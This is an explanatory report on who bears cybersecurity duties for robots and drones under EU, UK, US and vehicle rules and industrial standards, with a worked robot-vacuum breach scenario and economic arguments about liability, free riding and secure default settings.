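The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation after someone is harmed. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable if a robot is unsafe because it lacks a security update that was within the manufacturer's control. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they generally must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can presume that the robot was defective if it did not meet mandatory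 safety requirements designed to prevent that kind of harm.

The manufacturer owes the victim the same compensation even if an attacker contributed to the harm. A court can reduce it if the victim was also at fault, for example by ignoring an update. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and it protects bystanders as well as owners. People cannot claim under it merely because a stranger watched them through a camera, but they may be able to claim under EU data protection law.

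### Rules outside the EU and for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. An approval authority certifies the system for up to three years at a time. The manufacturer has to monitor attacks on vehicles on the road and report to the authority at least once a year. The EU has applied these rules to all new cars since July 2024. They generally don't cover small delivery robots that use pavements.

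The UK's rules for consumer products that can connect to a network, in force since April 2024, are much narrower than the EU's. They ban shared default passwords and require manufacturers to provide a way to report flaws and to say publicly how long they will provide updates. They set no minimum period for updates. A manufacturer could have met all three requirements and still sold vacuums with the DJI or Shark flaws.

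The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Its main rules for drones concern identification and country of origin. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast their identity, position, speed and altitude through a system called Remote ID. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* describes Remote ID as "highly unsecured". A false broadcast could therefore mislead an authority that relies on the system.

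In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to a list of equipment that cannot receive new approvals. It later exempted some products. The December decision did not withdraw approval from models already approved, so drones already in use could keep flying. The restriction may reduce the risk that a foreign government plants harmful code through a supplier. But where a drone is made is a poor test of its ordinary security, since an American drone can also accept commands from unauthorized users.

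Drone rules also divide responsibility for no-fly zones. According to *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, manufacturers typically load permanent zones into the drone, but authorities have few ways to enforce temporary ones, such as those around a large public event, if an attacker or the user makes the drone ignore them. In January 2025, DJI replaced its enforced zones in the United States with warnings, which left pilots to decide whether to enter.

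### Standards for factory robots

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they often determine what a customer can demand. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for robot manufacturers (Part 1) and for the integrators that build robots into a workplace (Part 2). These requirements apply only where an attack could affect safety, so they would not cover a leak of production data that endangers nobody.

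IEC 62443, the series behind the security zones described earlier, covers more of a factory's security and gives the operator its own tasks. Manufacturers have to develop products securely and handle flaws. Integrators have to assess the risks of the whole installation, divide it into zones and configure it securely. Operators need an ongoing security programme that covers passwords, access, updates and incidents. A factory that buys a certified robot can still fail to meet the standard, for example if nobody removes former employees' accounts.

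The EU is also preparing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. The first was published on 18 November 2026 and more than 30 are being prepared, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first standard sets out general principles that cover a product from design to disposal, and standards for particular kinds of product will follow. The Commission's examples include door locks, routers and password managers but no robots, so robot makers may have to rely on the general principles for some time.

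### Who has which duties

The table summarises the main duties in the EU. The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act are when each duty starts to apply, and some older robots are exempt.

| Party | Main duties under EU law | From | Tasks under factory standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents, and warn users | 11 September 2026 | Develop securely; handle flaws |
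| | Compensate for harm from defects, including missing security updates | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | |
| | Protect a machine's safety functions from tampering | 20 January 2027 | |
| | Assess risks, build in security and repair flaws during the support period | 11 December 2027 | |
| Component supplier | A manufacturer's duties for components it sells separately; possible liability for defective ones | Same dates | Develop components securely |
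| Importer or distributor | Check the manufacturer's marks and documents, pass on reports of flaws and stop selling unsafe products | 11 December 2027 | None |
| Integrator | A manufacturer's duties for machines it completes, or for products it substantially changes and sells | 20 January 2027 for machinery; 11 December 2027 for cybersecurity | Assess the installation; create zones; configure securely |
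| Operator | None under the Cyber Resilience Act; under other laws, keep work equipment safe and, in important sectors, manage cyber risks and report incidents | Already applies | Manage access, updates and incidents |
| Household owner | No duty to install updates, though refusing them may reduce compensation | – | None |

The word "operator" can be confusing because the Cyber Resilience Act uses "economic operators" for companies that make, import or sell a product, and has no term for the company that runs the robot. The Act relies on somebody to install the robot properly and apply the updates, but does not require anyone to do so.

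### A cloud flaw in a household robot

Suppose a manufacturer's cloud lets any customer control any of its robot vacuums in the EU. A criminal discovers this, watches families through the vacuums' cameras and steers one vacuum under its owner's feet. The owner falls and breaks her wrist. The manufacturer learns of the attack at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028.

The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 2 March and the full notification by 9 a.m. on 4 March. If the manufacturer repairs the cloud on 10 March, its final report on the flaw is due by 24 March. The attack probably also counts as a severe incident, which requires a separate final report within a month of the full notification. Because strangers watched the families, the manufacturer also has to notify a data protection authority, normally within 72 hours.

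The Act sets no deadline in hours for warning owners. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team can warn owners itself. The other duties depend on when the vacuum went on the market.

| Task | Vacuum from October 2026 | Vacuum from June 2027 | Vacuum from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the attack and warn owners | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Repair the cloud | No duty under the Act; other laws may require it | No duty under the Act; other laws may require it | Manufacturer, "without delay" |
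| Install any update on the vacuum | Owner, unless it updates itself | Owner, unless it updates itself | Normally automatic; owner can refuse |
| Compensate for the broken wrist | Older liability rules, which are less clear about software | Manufacturer, if the vacuum was defective | Manufacturer, if the vacuum was defective |

The reporting duty covers robots of any age, but the duty to repair flaws covers only robots that go on the market from 11 December 2027 or are substantially modified after that date. Under the Act, the manufacturer of an older vacuum must therefore report the flaw in its cloud service within a day, but doesn't have to fix it.

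Other laws fill part of this gap. EU consumer law makes the seller responsible for security updates for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect them, although a shop can't fix the cloud service without the manufacturer's help. Data protection law requires the company to secure the video it handles. If old and new vacuums share a cloud service, fixing it for the new ones would also protect the old ones.

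"Without delay" is also vague. Twenty weeks, the time SharkNinja took, would be hard to defend for a change to a company's own cloud, especially while criminals were using the flaw, but might be easier to defend for a change to a robot's safety software that needed months of testing. Authorities and courts will have to set the limit.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured owner can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. She normally has three years to start a claim after learning about the harm, the defect and who is liable. For most injuries, the right to compensation ends ten years after the vacuum went on the market.

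### Duties that fall to nobody

The largest gap comes after the support period ends. The Act's text on EUR-Lex sets no end date for the reporting duty, so the manufacturer apparently still has to report exploited flaws and warn users. But it no longer has to fix the flaws. If a factory arm has ten years of support and works for fifteen, the operator has to isolate it, replace it or accept the risk for the last five. A household can disconnect an old robot vacuum from the internet if it still works offline. It is unclear how far manufacturers will be liable for missing updates after support ends.

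A manufacturer that closes down leaves a similar gap, possibly much earlier. It must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it stops operating, but nobody has to take over the repairs or keep its cloud services running.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, someone who substantially modifies a robot and then supplies it to others in the course of business becomes the manufacturer of the changed part, or of the whole robot if the change affects its overall security. A university that replaces the software on its own humanoid and keeps the robot does not become a manufacturer. The original manufacturer can hardly fix software it has never seen, so nobody has a clear duty under the Act to fix the new software.

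The Machinery Regulation is stricter than the Cyber Resilience Act because a business that substantially changes its own machine takes on a manufacturer's duties even if it never sells the machine. Private individuals who change a machine for their own use are exempt. A factory that reprograms a robot's safety system may therefore have to reassess the machine's safety without having to fix the new software under the Cyber Resilience Act.

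Nobody has to warn bystanders. The manufacturer informs users, but that doesn't include a person whose garden a delivery drone flies over. That person can claim compensation for an injury but may never learn that a stranger was watching through the drone's camera.

### AI and one-time certification

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has already overtaken much of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act does not demand flawless products, only that manufacturers assess risks, handle flaws and ship updates. In his view, this makes sense only if four assumptions hold:

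1. Finding flaws is slow, skilled human work.
2. A manufacturer can know which exploitable flaws its product has on the day it goes on sale.
3. Exploitation is rare enough to notice.
4. Repairs keep pace with the discovery of flaws.

He thinks the Act can still work without the first assumption. If AI agents find thousands of flaws, a manufacturer can repair the most dangerous ones first and document its reasons. But he argues that AI has also invalidated the other three assumptions, which makes the certificate meaningless. For example, a camera could pass every check, and a week later an AI agent could find a way into it for about $100. Because nobody has modified the camera, it would need no new assessment and would keep its CE mark.

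The falling price of finding flaws supports this argument. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws planted by the organisers in 54 million lines of code, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, for about $152 a task. Mayoral-Vilches also cites an analysis of 3,549 exploited flaws, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025.

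These medians may exaggerate the change. If the analysis groups flaws by year of disclosure, attackers have had years to exploit a flaw from 2018, while one from 2025 appears only if somebody exploited it quickly. The analysis also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody has exploited. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of software flaws, which suggests that exploitation is still rare enough for reports of it to be useful.

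His claim that defenders cannot win the race to repair flaws also conflicts with evidence he cites. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers got in through 28.3%. The difference disappeared when the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion. This suggests a fairly even contest, at least where a defender can install a patch immediately, but a factory that waits weeks for a planned stoppage is in a much worse position.

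The manufacturer's duties under the Act continue after the sale. Throughout the support period, the manufacturer must update its risk assessment, test the product regularly and repair flaws without delay. If it has reason to believe that the product no longer meets the requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall the product immediately. If an outside body has examined the design, that body must follow changes in the state of the art and periodically audit how the manufacturer handles flaws.

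EU product law generally applies to each unit when it goes on the market, so manufacturers must keep complying with the rule against selling products with known exploitable flaws after a model's first assessment. If an AI agent finds a serious flaw in a vacuum in March, the manufacturer can't rely on January's assessment to keep shipping the same vacuum in April.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous defence by an AI agent as a remedy, and tested it on Unitree's humanoid and Hookii's mower. He describes both robots as having been "conformant" before he added the defence, which is doubtful. The humanoid's shared encryption keys and the mower's open maintenance service would probably have breached the requirements for access control and secure default settings if those requirements had already applied. The tests show that insecure robots are easy to attack, but not that robots built to comply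 with the Act would be.

Part of his criticism is still valid. Most robot makers will assess themselves, so no outside body will routinely check whether they keep testing. A standard based on "known" flaws is also weak when a manufacturer can avoid knowing about a flaw by not looking for it. He proposes assessing products against a regularly updated description of what attackers' tools can do. This is sensible, and without changing the law, authorities could introduce a modest version by advising manufacturers that "effective and regular tests" include running current AI tools on every release.

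He also proposes continuous certification, in which an AI agent of the kind his company sells keeps testing the product and helps repair it. He acknowledges that the agent would still need human supervision and add costs for manufacturers. The three-year certificates for carmakers under UN Regulation 155 are a simpler model, because they require regular review but no particular product.

Once support for a robot ends, the Act does not require anyone to repair a flaw that an AI agent finds in it. The robot's CE mark still looks the same as the mark on a new one, and more frequent certification would not help.

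## Arguments about who should pay and who should decide

Legal minimums matter more because competition often doesn't push manufacturers to make robots secure. Economists have several explanations for this, and their work also suggests who should pay for protection. A separate question is who should decide how much speed, battery life or freedom to give up for it.

### Why the market supplies too little security

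Someone buying a robot mower can see how well it cuts grass, but not whether its server still has a default password. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what can happen when only the seller knows a product's quality. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrate his argument with a town that has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000.

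A robot maker has a similar problem, except that it chooses the quality of what it sells. If better security adds $20 to the cost of a mower and buyers can't check the difference, a careful maker has to accept a lower profit or lose sales to a cheaper rival. Anderson and Moore add that vendors often don't know how secure their own software is. Alias Robotics' *CS4R*, the programme of a 2020 workshop, partly blames customers for not asking for security, which leaves manufacturers little incentive to build it in.

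Careless manufacturers could suffer from a bad reputation, but only if owners recognised attacks. *Scarcity of User Information and the Link Between Computer Security and Reliability* analyses how much manufacturers will invest when users find it too costly to tell a security failure from an ordinary fault. Amateur drone pilots are in that position because they usually can't tell jamming from a faulty receiver.

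Publicity helps get security flaws fixed. Anderson and Moore cite research in which software vendors repaired flaws faster when they were publicly disclosed, although attacks also increased. Unitree likewise responded to researchers after their complaints became public. But publicity affects only the robots that somebody has examined.

Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for other people's safety. Anderson and Moore cite Varian's observation that a computer owner might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping the disk, but not to stop it from attacking somebody else's website. Similarly, the owner of a humanoid gains little from protection that mainly stops the robot from infecting a neighbour's. Someone in a garden under a delivery drone has no part in the sale.

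A company that doesn't pay for its failures may also spend its security budget badly. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually refuse a refund by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff who grew careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. Banks in the two countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

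Long sales chains make it even harder to hold anyone responsible. *Robot hazards* (2018), which Mayoral-Vilches co-wrote, describes how makers of collaborative robot arms expanded quickly through distributors, resellers and integrators while charging far less than makers of traditional arms. It asks who would be responsible for the damage if an attacker used a known flaw that nobody had patched.

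### When neither the maker nor the operator invests

Protection often depends on more than one party. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems where everyone's efforts add up from "weakest link" systems, where the smallest effort determines the result.

Suppose attacks on a factory robot arm will cost its maker $8,000 in lost sales and its operator $8,000 in lost production. Each can buy one protection for $6,000. In the first case, each protection stops a different half of the attacks, as unique passwords and a separate network might. In the second, the protections stop all the attacks if both are in place and none otherwise, like an update that the maker has to write and the operator has to install. The table shows how much each party gains or loses compared with doing nothing.

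| Who invests | Efforts add up: maker | Efforts add up: operator | Both needed: maker | Both needed: operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maker only | −$2,000 | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | 0 |
| Operator only | +$4,000 | −$2,000 | 0 | −$6,000 |
| Both | +$2,000 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |

When security depends on the sum of both parties' efforts, the maker and the operator are each $2,000 better off doing nothing, whatever the other does. So neither invests, although together they would gain $4,000 by investing. Economists call this reliance on another party's spending free riding.

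In Varian's model, the parties can choose any amount of effort, and the one with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. This may be the wrong party, since a hospital with a lot to lose might pay guards and consultants to protect a robot that its maker could have secured for much less.

The update is a different problem, because each party would pay if it were sure that the other would too. A party that expects the other to do nothing won't pay, because its $6,000 would be wasted. Varian shows that the parties can avoid this outcome if one acts first and the other can see that it has. A maker could act first by publicly committing to a long support period and publishing its record of past updates.

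When security depends on the parties' combined effort, acting first can have the opposite effect, because the first party can do nothing and leave the work to the second. The robot maker was in this position when it said at the 2018 developers' conference that security was "up to the user".

The two versions also call for different liability rules. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm even if it was careful. A maker that had to cover the operator's losses as well as its own would provide unique passwords, because they would cost it $6,000 and save it $8,000. But strict liability would not get the update installed, because an operator whose losses the maker covers has no reason to stop the arm. Varian shows that a negligence rule can work in the update case. A court sets a standard of care, and a party that falls short of it pays the other's losses. An operator that ignored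 a finished update would then risk $16,000 to save $6,000.

Some security engineers reject the idea that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues that properly designed systems have spare protection, as planes and bridges do. For example, a robot arm whose speed is limited by separate hardware is less dangerous if the operator misses an update. But spare protection makes free riding more tempting, because each party knows the system can survive its neglect.

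### Making the cheapest preventer responsible

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should find the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", and make that party responsible. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, traces this rule to Calabresi's 1970 book, which aimed to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. *An Exploration of Strict Products Liability and the Internet of Things* (2018), from the US digital-rights group CDT, applies the same idea to connected devices.

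| Protection | Usual cheapest preventer | Why | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique credentials | Manufacturer | It can create them automatically during production | On robots already sold, the operator may have to replace a shared password |
| Network separation | Operator, with the integrator's help | They know which other machines share the network | A robot with its own mobile connection bypasses the operator's network |
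| Installing updates | Manufacturer for home robots; operator for factory arms | A vacuum can update itself overnight, but only the factory knows when an arm can stop | An update that might disable a medical or care robot needs both parties |
| Extra sensors | Unclear | The cost depends on where the robot will work | See the example below |

Suppose a second positioning sensor costs $20 if the manufacturer fits it in the factory and $200 if an operator adds it later. Out of 1,000 drones, 50 will fly where GNSS spoofing is likely. Fitting all 1,000 in the factory costs $20,000, while adding the sensor to those 50 costs $10,000, so the operators can protect the drones for less. If more than 100 drones were at risk, fitting the sensors in the factory would be cheaper. But the manufacturer doesn't know where its customers will fly, and the operators may not know where spoofing is common. The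 supplier of the GNSS receiver might be able to reject the false signals for less than the manufacturer or the operators would spend on sensors.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when nobody knows who could prevent a harm most cheaply, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily find that party and induce it to act. For most robots, this points to the manufacturer, which already has contracts with its suppliers and a way to reach its customers. It could offer the extra sensor at cost to operators in risky areas, whereas a household has no practical way to bargain with a chip supplier.

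The cheapest solution can be unfair. A neighbour could avoid a falling drone by staying out of the garden, and this might sometimes cost less than another sensor, but few people would accept that as a reason to make the neighbour responsible. Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency as only one ground for choosing a rule, along with the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice.

Posner considers the search for the cheapest preventer a useful starting point for thinking about the law, but criticises Calabresi for using it to condemn negligence law as irrational without studying that law's effects. Later research found that negligence law does reduce accidents. The robot costs in the table are mostly informed guesses, so they can show where a duty should start but shouldn't settle every case.

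*Liability for Robots* proposes combining negligence with strict liability. A careless operator or victim would pay for an accident, and the manufacturer would pay if neither was careless. This would give operators a reason to install updates and manufacturers a reason to make safer robots. But the proposal is about accidents, and attacks would complicate it. A manufacturer that sold a badly protected vacuum could avoid paying by blaming the family that kept the default password. Courts would therefore have to expect much less of a household than of a factory.

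*Punishing Robots*, by Galasso and Luo, describes an expected shift in liability from users to manufacturers, for instance from drivers to the makers of driverless cars, as machines take over more decisions. The reasoning applies to security too, because a user who no longer steers the machine has fewer chances to notice that an attacker has taken control of it.

### Who should set the balance between security and performance

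The party that pays for a protection isn't always the best one to decide how strong it should be. For example, a manufacturer can cheaply encrypt every message without knowing whether a customer's task can tolerate the added delay.

Designers know best how much time the control loop can spare and which protections will fit into it. UK-RAS Network's *Security and Privacy in Assistive Robotics* (2023), a paper on care robots by British roboticists and other specialists, recommends that designers weigh the user's needs and abilities against the robot's computing power and the burden of security. It also recommends hiding the complexity, since someone with dementia can't be expected to manage certificates. The paper cites an IBM finding that human error causes more than 95% of security incidents. Its examples include default passwords and missing patches, and designers could have made many of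 these errors impossible.

But designers work for companies with interests of their own. Anderson and Moore observe that companies building a software platform commonly neglect security while they compete for customers, then add too much of it to lock those customers in. A robot maker could block other firms' grippers and call it a security measure. To answer this suspicion, a company could publish its timing measurements and its reasons for each restriction, so that independent engineers could check whether the restriction is necessary.

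Operators know more about the task. A warehouse manager knows what half an hour of downtime costs and whether people walk among the robots. Operators also already carry some of the responsibility. According to the UK-RAS Network, liability for a care robot's personal data under UK law would most likely fall on the organisation that runs the robot, so it is reasonable for that organisation to have a say in how the data are protected.

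However, letting operators choose can give manufacturers an excuse to do nothing. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* (2021), which uses data from Alias Robotics, criticizes several manufacturers for passing the problem on to their customers or dismissing it. Operators may also choose badly, because they notice every minute of downtime while much of the harm from an attack falls on others. A car factory with its own security staff can probably manage this choice, but a café with one serving robot probably can't and would do better to choose from a few settings the manufacturer has tested.

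Owners have paid for the machine and may want to repair or improve it. In a longer version of their survey, Anderson and Moore warn that when security mechanisms control which accessories a product accepts, or otherwise serve the seller's business, the "system owner becomes the enemy". In 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked US copyright authorities to let owners bypass the software locks on cars and tractors. Manufacturers including John Deere objected, partly on safety grounds. The authorities allowed owners to bypass the locks for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification, after a year's delay.

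The safety objection has some support among roboticists. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Alan Winfield describes an experiment in which one small robot helped another that stood in for a human. Reversing the sign of one value in the helpful robot's software made it aggressive. Winfield concludes that users and support engineers should have no access to a robot's ethics settings, because they could make the robot dangerous by mistake or on purpose. He was writing about ethical rules, but the argument also applies to a setting that turns off collision detection.

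But locking owners out also creates a security risk. Azdoufal found DJI's cloud flaw because he wanted to steer his own vacuum, and Laflamme and his colleague had to get inside a Go2 they had bought. If owners couldn't examine their robots, criminals might be the first to find such flaws. Owners should therefore be able to inspect everything and change most things, but not remove protections that other people rely on.

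Bystanders need someone to represent them, and a regulator is the obvious candidate. Winfield argues that engineering alone can't guarantee the security of ethical robots, so regulators and legislators have to act. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes roboticists and philosophers, spreads responsibility across companies, universities, governments and users. It proposes that robots with a broad effect on society should behave in ways that everyone affected has good reason to accept, even those who lose out. A sale between a drone maker and a delivery company can't meet that standard by itself, because the people living under the route never agreed to it.

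Regulators usually know less than designers about control loops and less than operators about the task. A rule requiring encryption of every message could delay a walking robot's control signals enough to make it fall, and a rule written for today's attacks may be useless in five years. Araiza-Illan and colleagues want governments to work with industry experts and update their rules continually, but this gives the companies that supply the experts a chance to weaken the rules. A regulator can reduce both problems by requiring results instead of methods. For example, it could require that no stranger can command the robot and let the designer decide how to do this in the milliseconds available.

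### Secure defaults that owners and operators can change

These arguments support a compromise. The manufacturer delivers the robot with its protections on and tells customers how much each one reduces performance. An operator or owner can weaken most of them after proving their identity, and the robot records who changed what and when. The regulator names a few protections that nobody can turn off while the robot works near the public. A person who weakens a setting becomes responsible for harm that the original setting would have prevented, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the rest.

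| Robot | Setting at delivery | Who can change it | What stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Remote access off; all commands authenticated | Integrator or operator, from a named account | Speed limits near people; physical emergency stop |
| Delivery drone | Tested alarm threshold for false positions | Operator, within a tested range | Authentication of flight commands |
| Household robot | Automatic updates on; only the owner's account can connect | Owner, with a button inside the casing | Check that the account owns the robot |

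The compromise works best on the factory arm. If authentication makes one fast connection miss its deadline, the integrator can turn it off for that connection, provided the cable stays inside a locked cabinet. The next engineer can see from the record that the cabinet is now part of the robot's security. The main danger is that an integrator in a hurry turns off several protections during installation and nobody turns them back on, so temporary changes should expire automatically.

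The delivery drone is a harder case because a record helps investigators after a crash but doesn't protect the person underneath. The operator, who deals with the false alarms, can reasonably adjust the alarm threshold. But flight commands must come from an authenticated sender, because a mistake in authentication endangers people who had no say in the decision. Changing a setting on the whole fleet should also require two employees, so that one stolen password can't weaken the security of every drone.

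Manufacturers could also abuse the system by choosing defaults so strict that a drone lands whenever its GNSS signal is briefly interrupted. Every operator would have to relax the setting, and the manufacturer could then blame them for any accident. If the records show that nine out of ten operators changed the same default in the first week, the default is badly designed, and the manufacturer should remain responsible for it.

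Most people will probably never open a home robot's settings page, so in practice the manufacturer's defaults will decide how it is set up. This is a strong reason for the regulator to check the defaults on home robots more closely than those on factory arms. The few owners who want to install their own software can still use the button inside the casing.

A home robot's record of when somebody turned the camera on or changed the cleaning hours reveals a good deal about a family, and a manufacturer might search it for a reason to refuse a repair. The robot should store the record locally and limit it to security settings, and the manufacturer should see it only if the owner agrees or a court orders it. Other people in the home also need to know about some changes. If one partner gives an outside account access to the camera, a light on the robot could warn the other, who may never have used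 the app.
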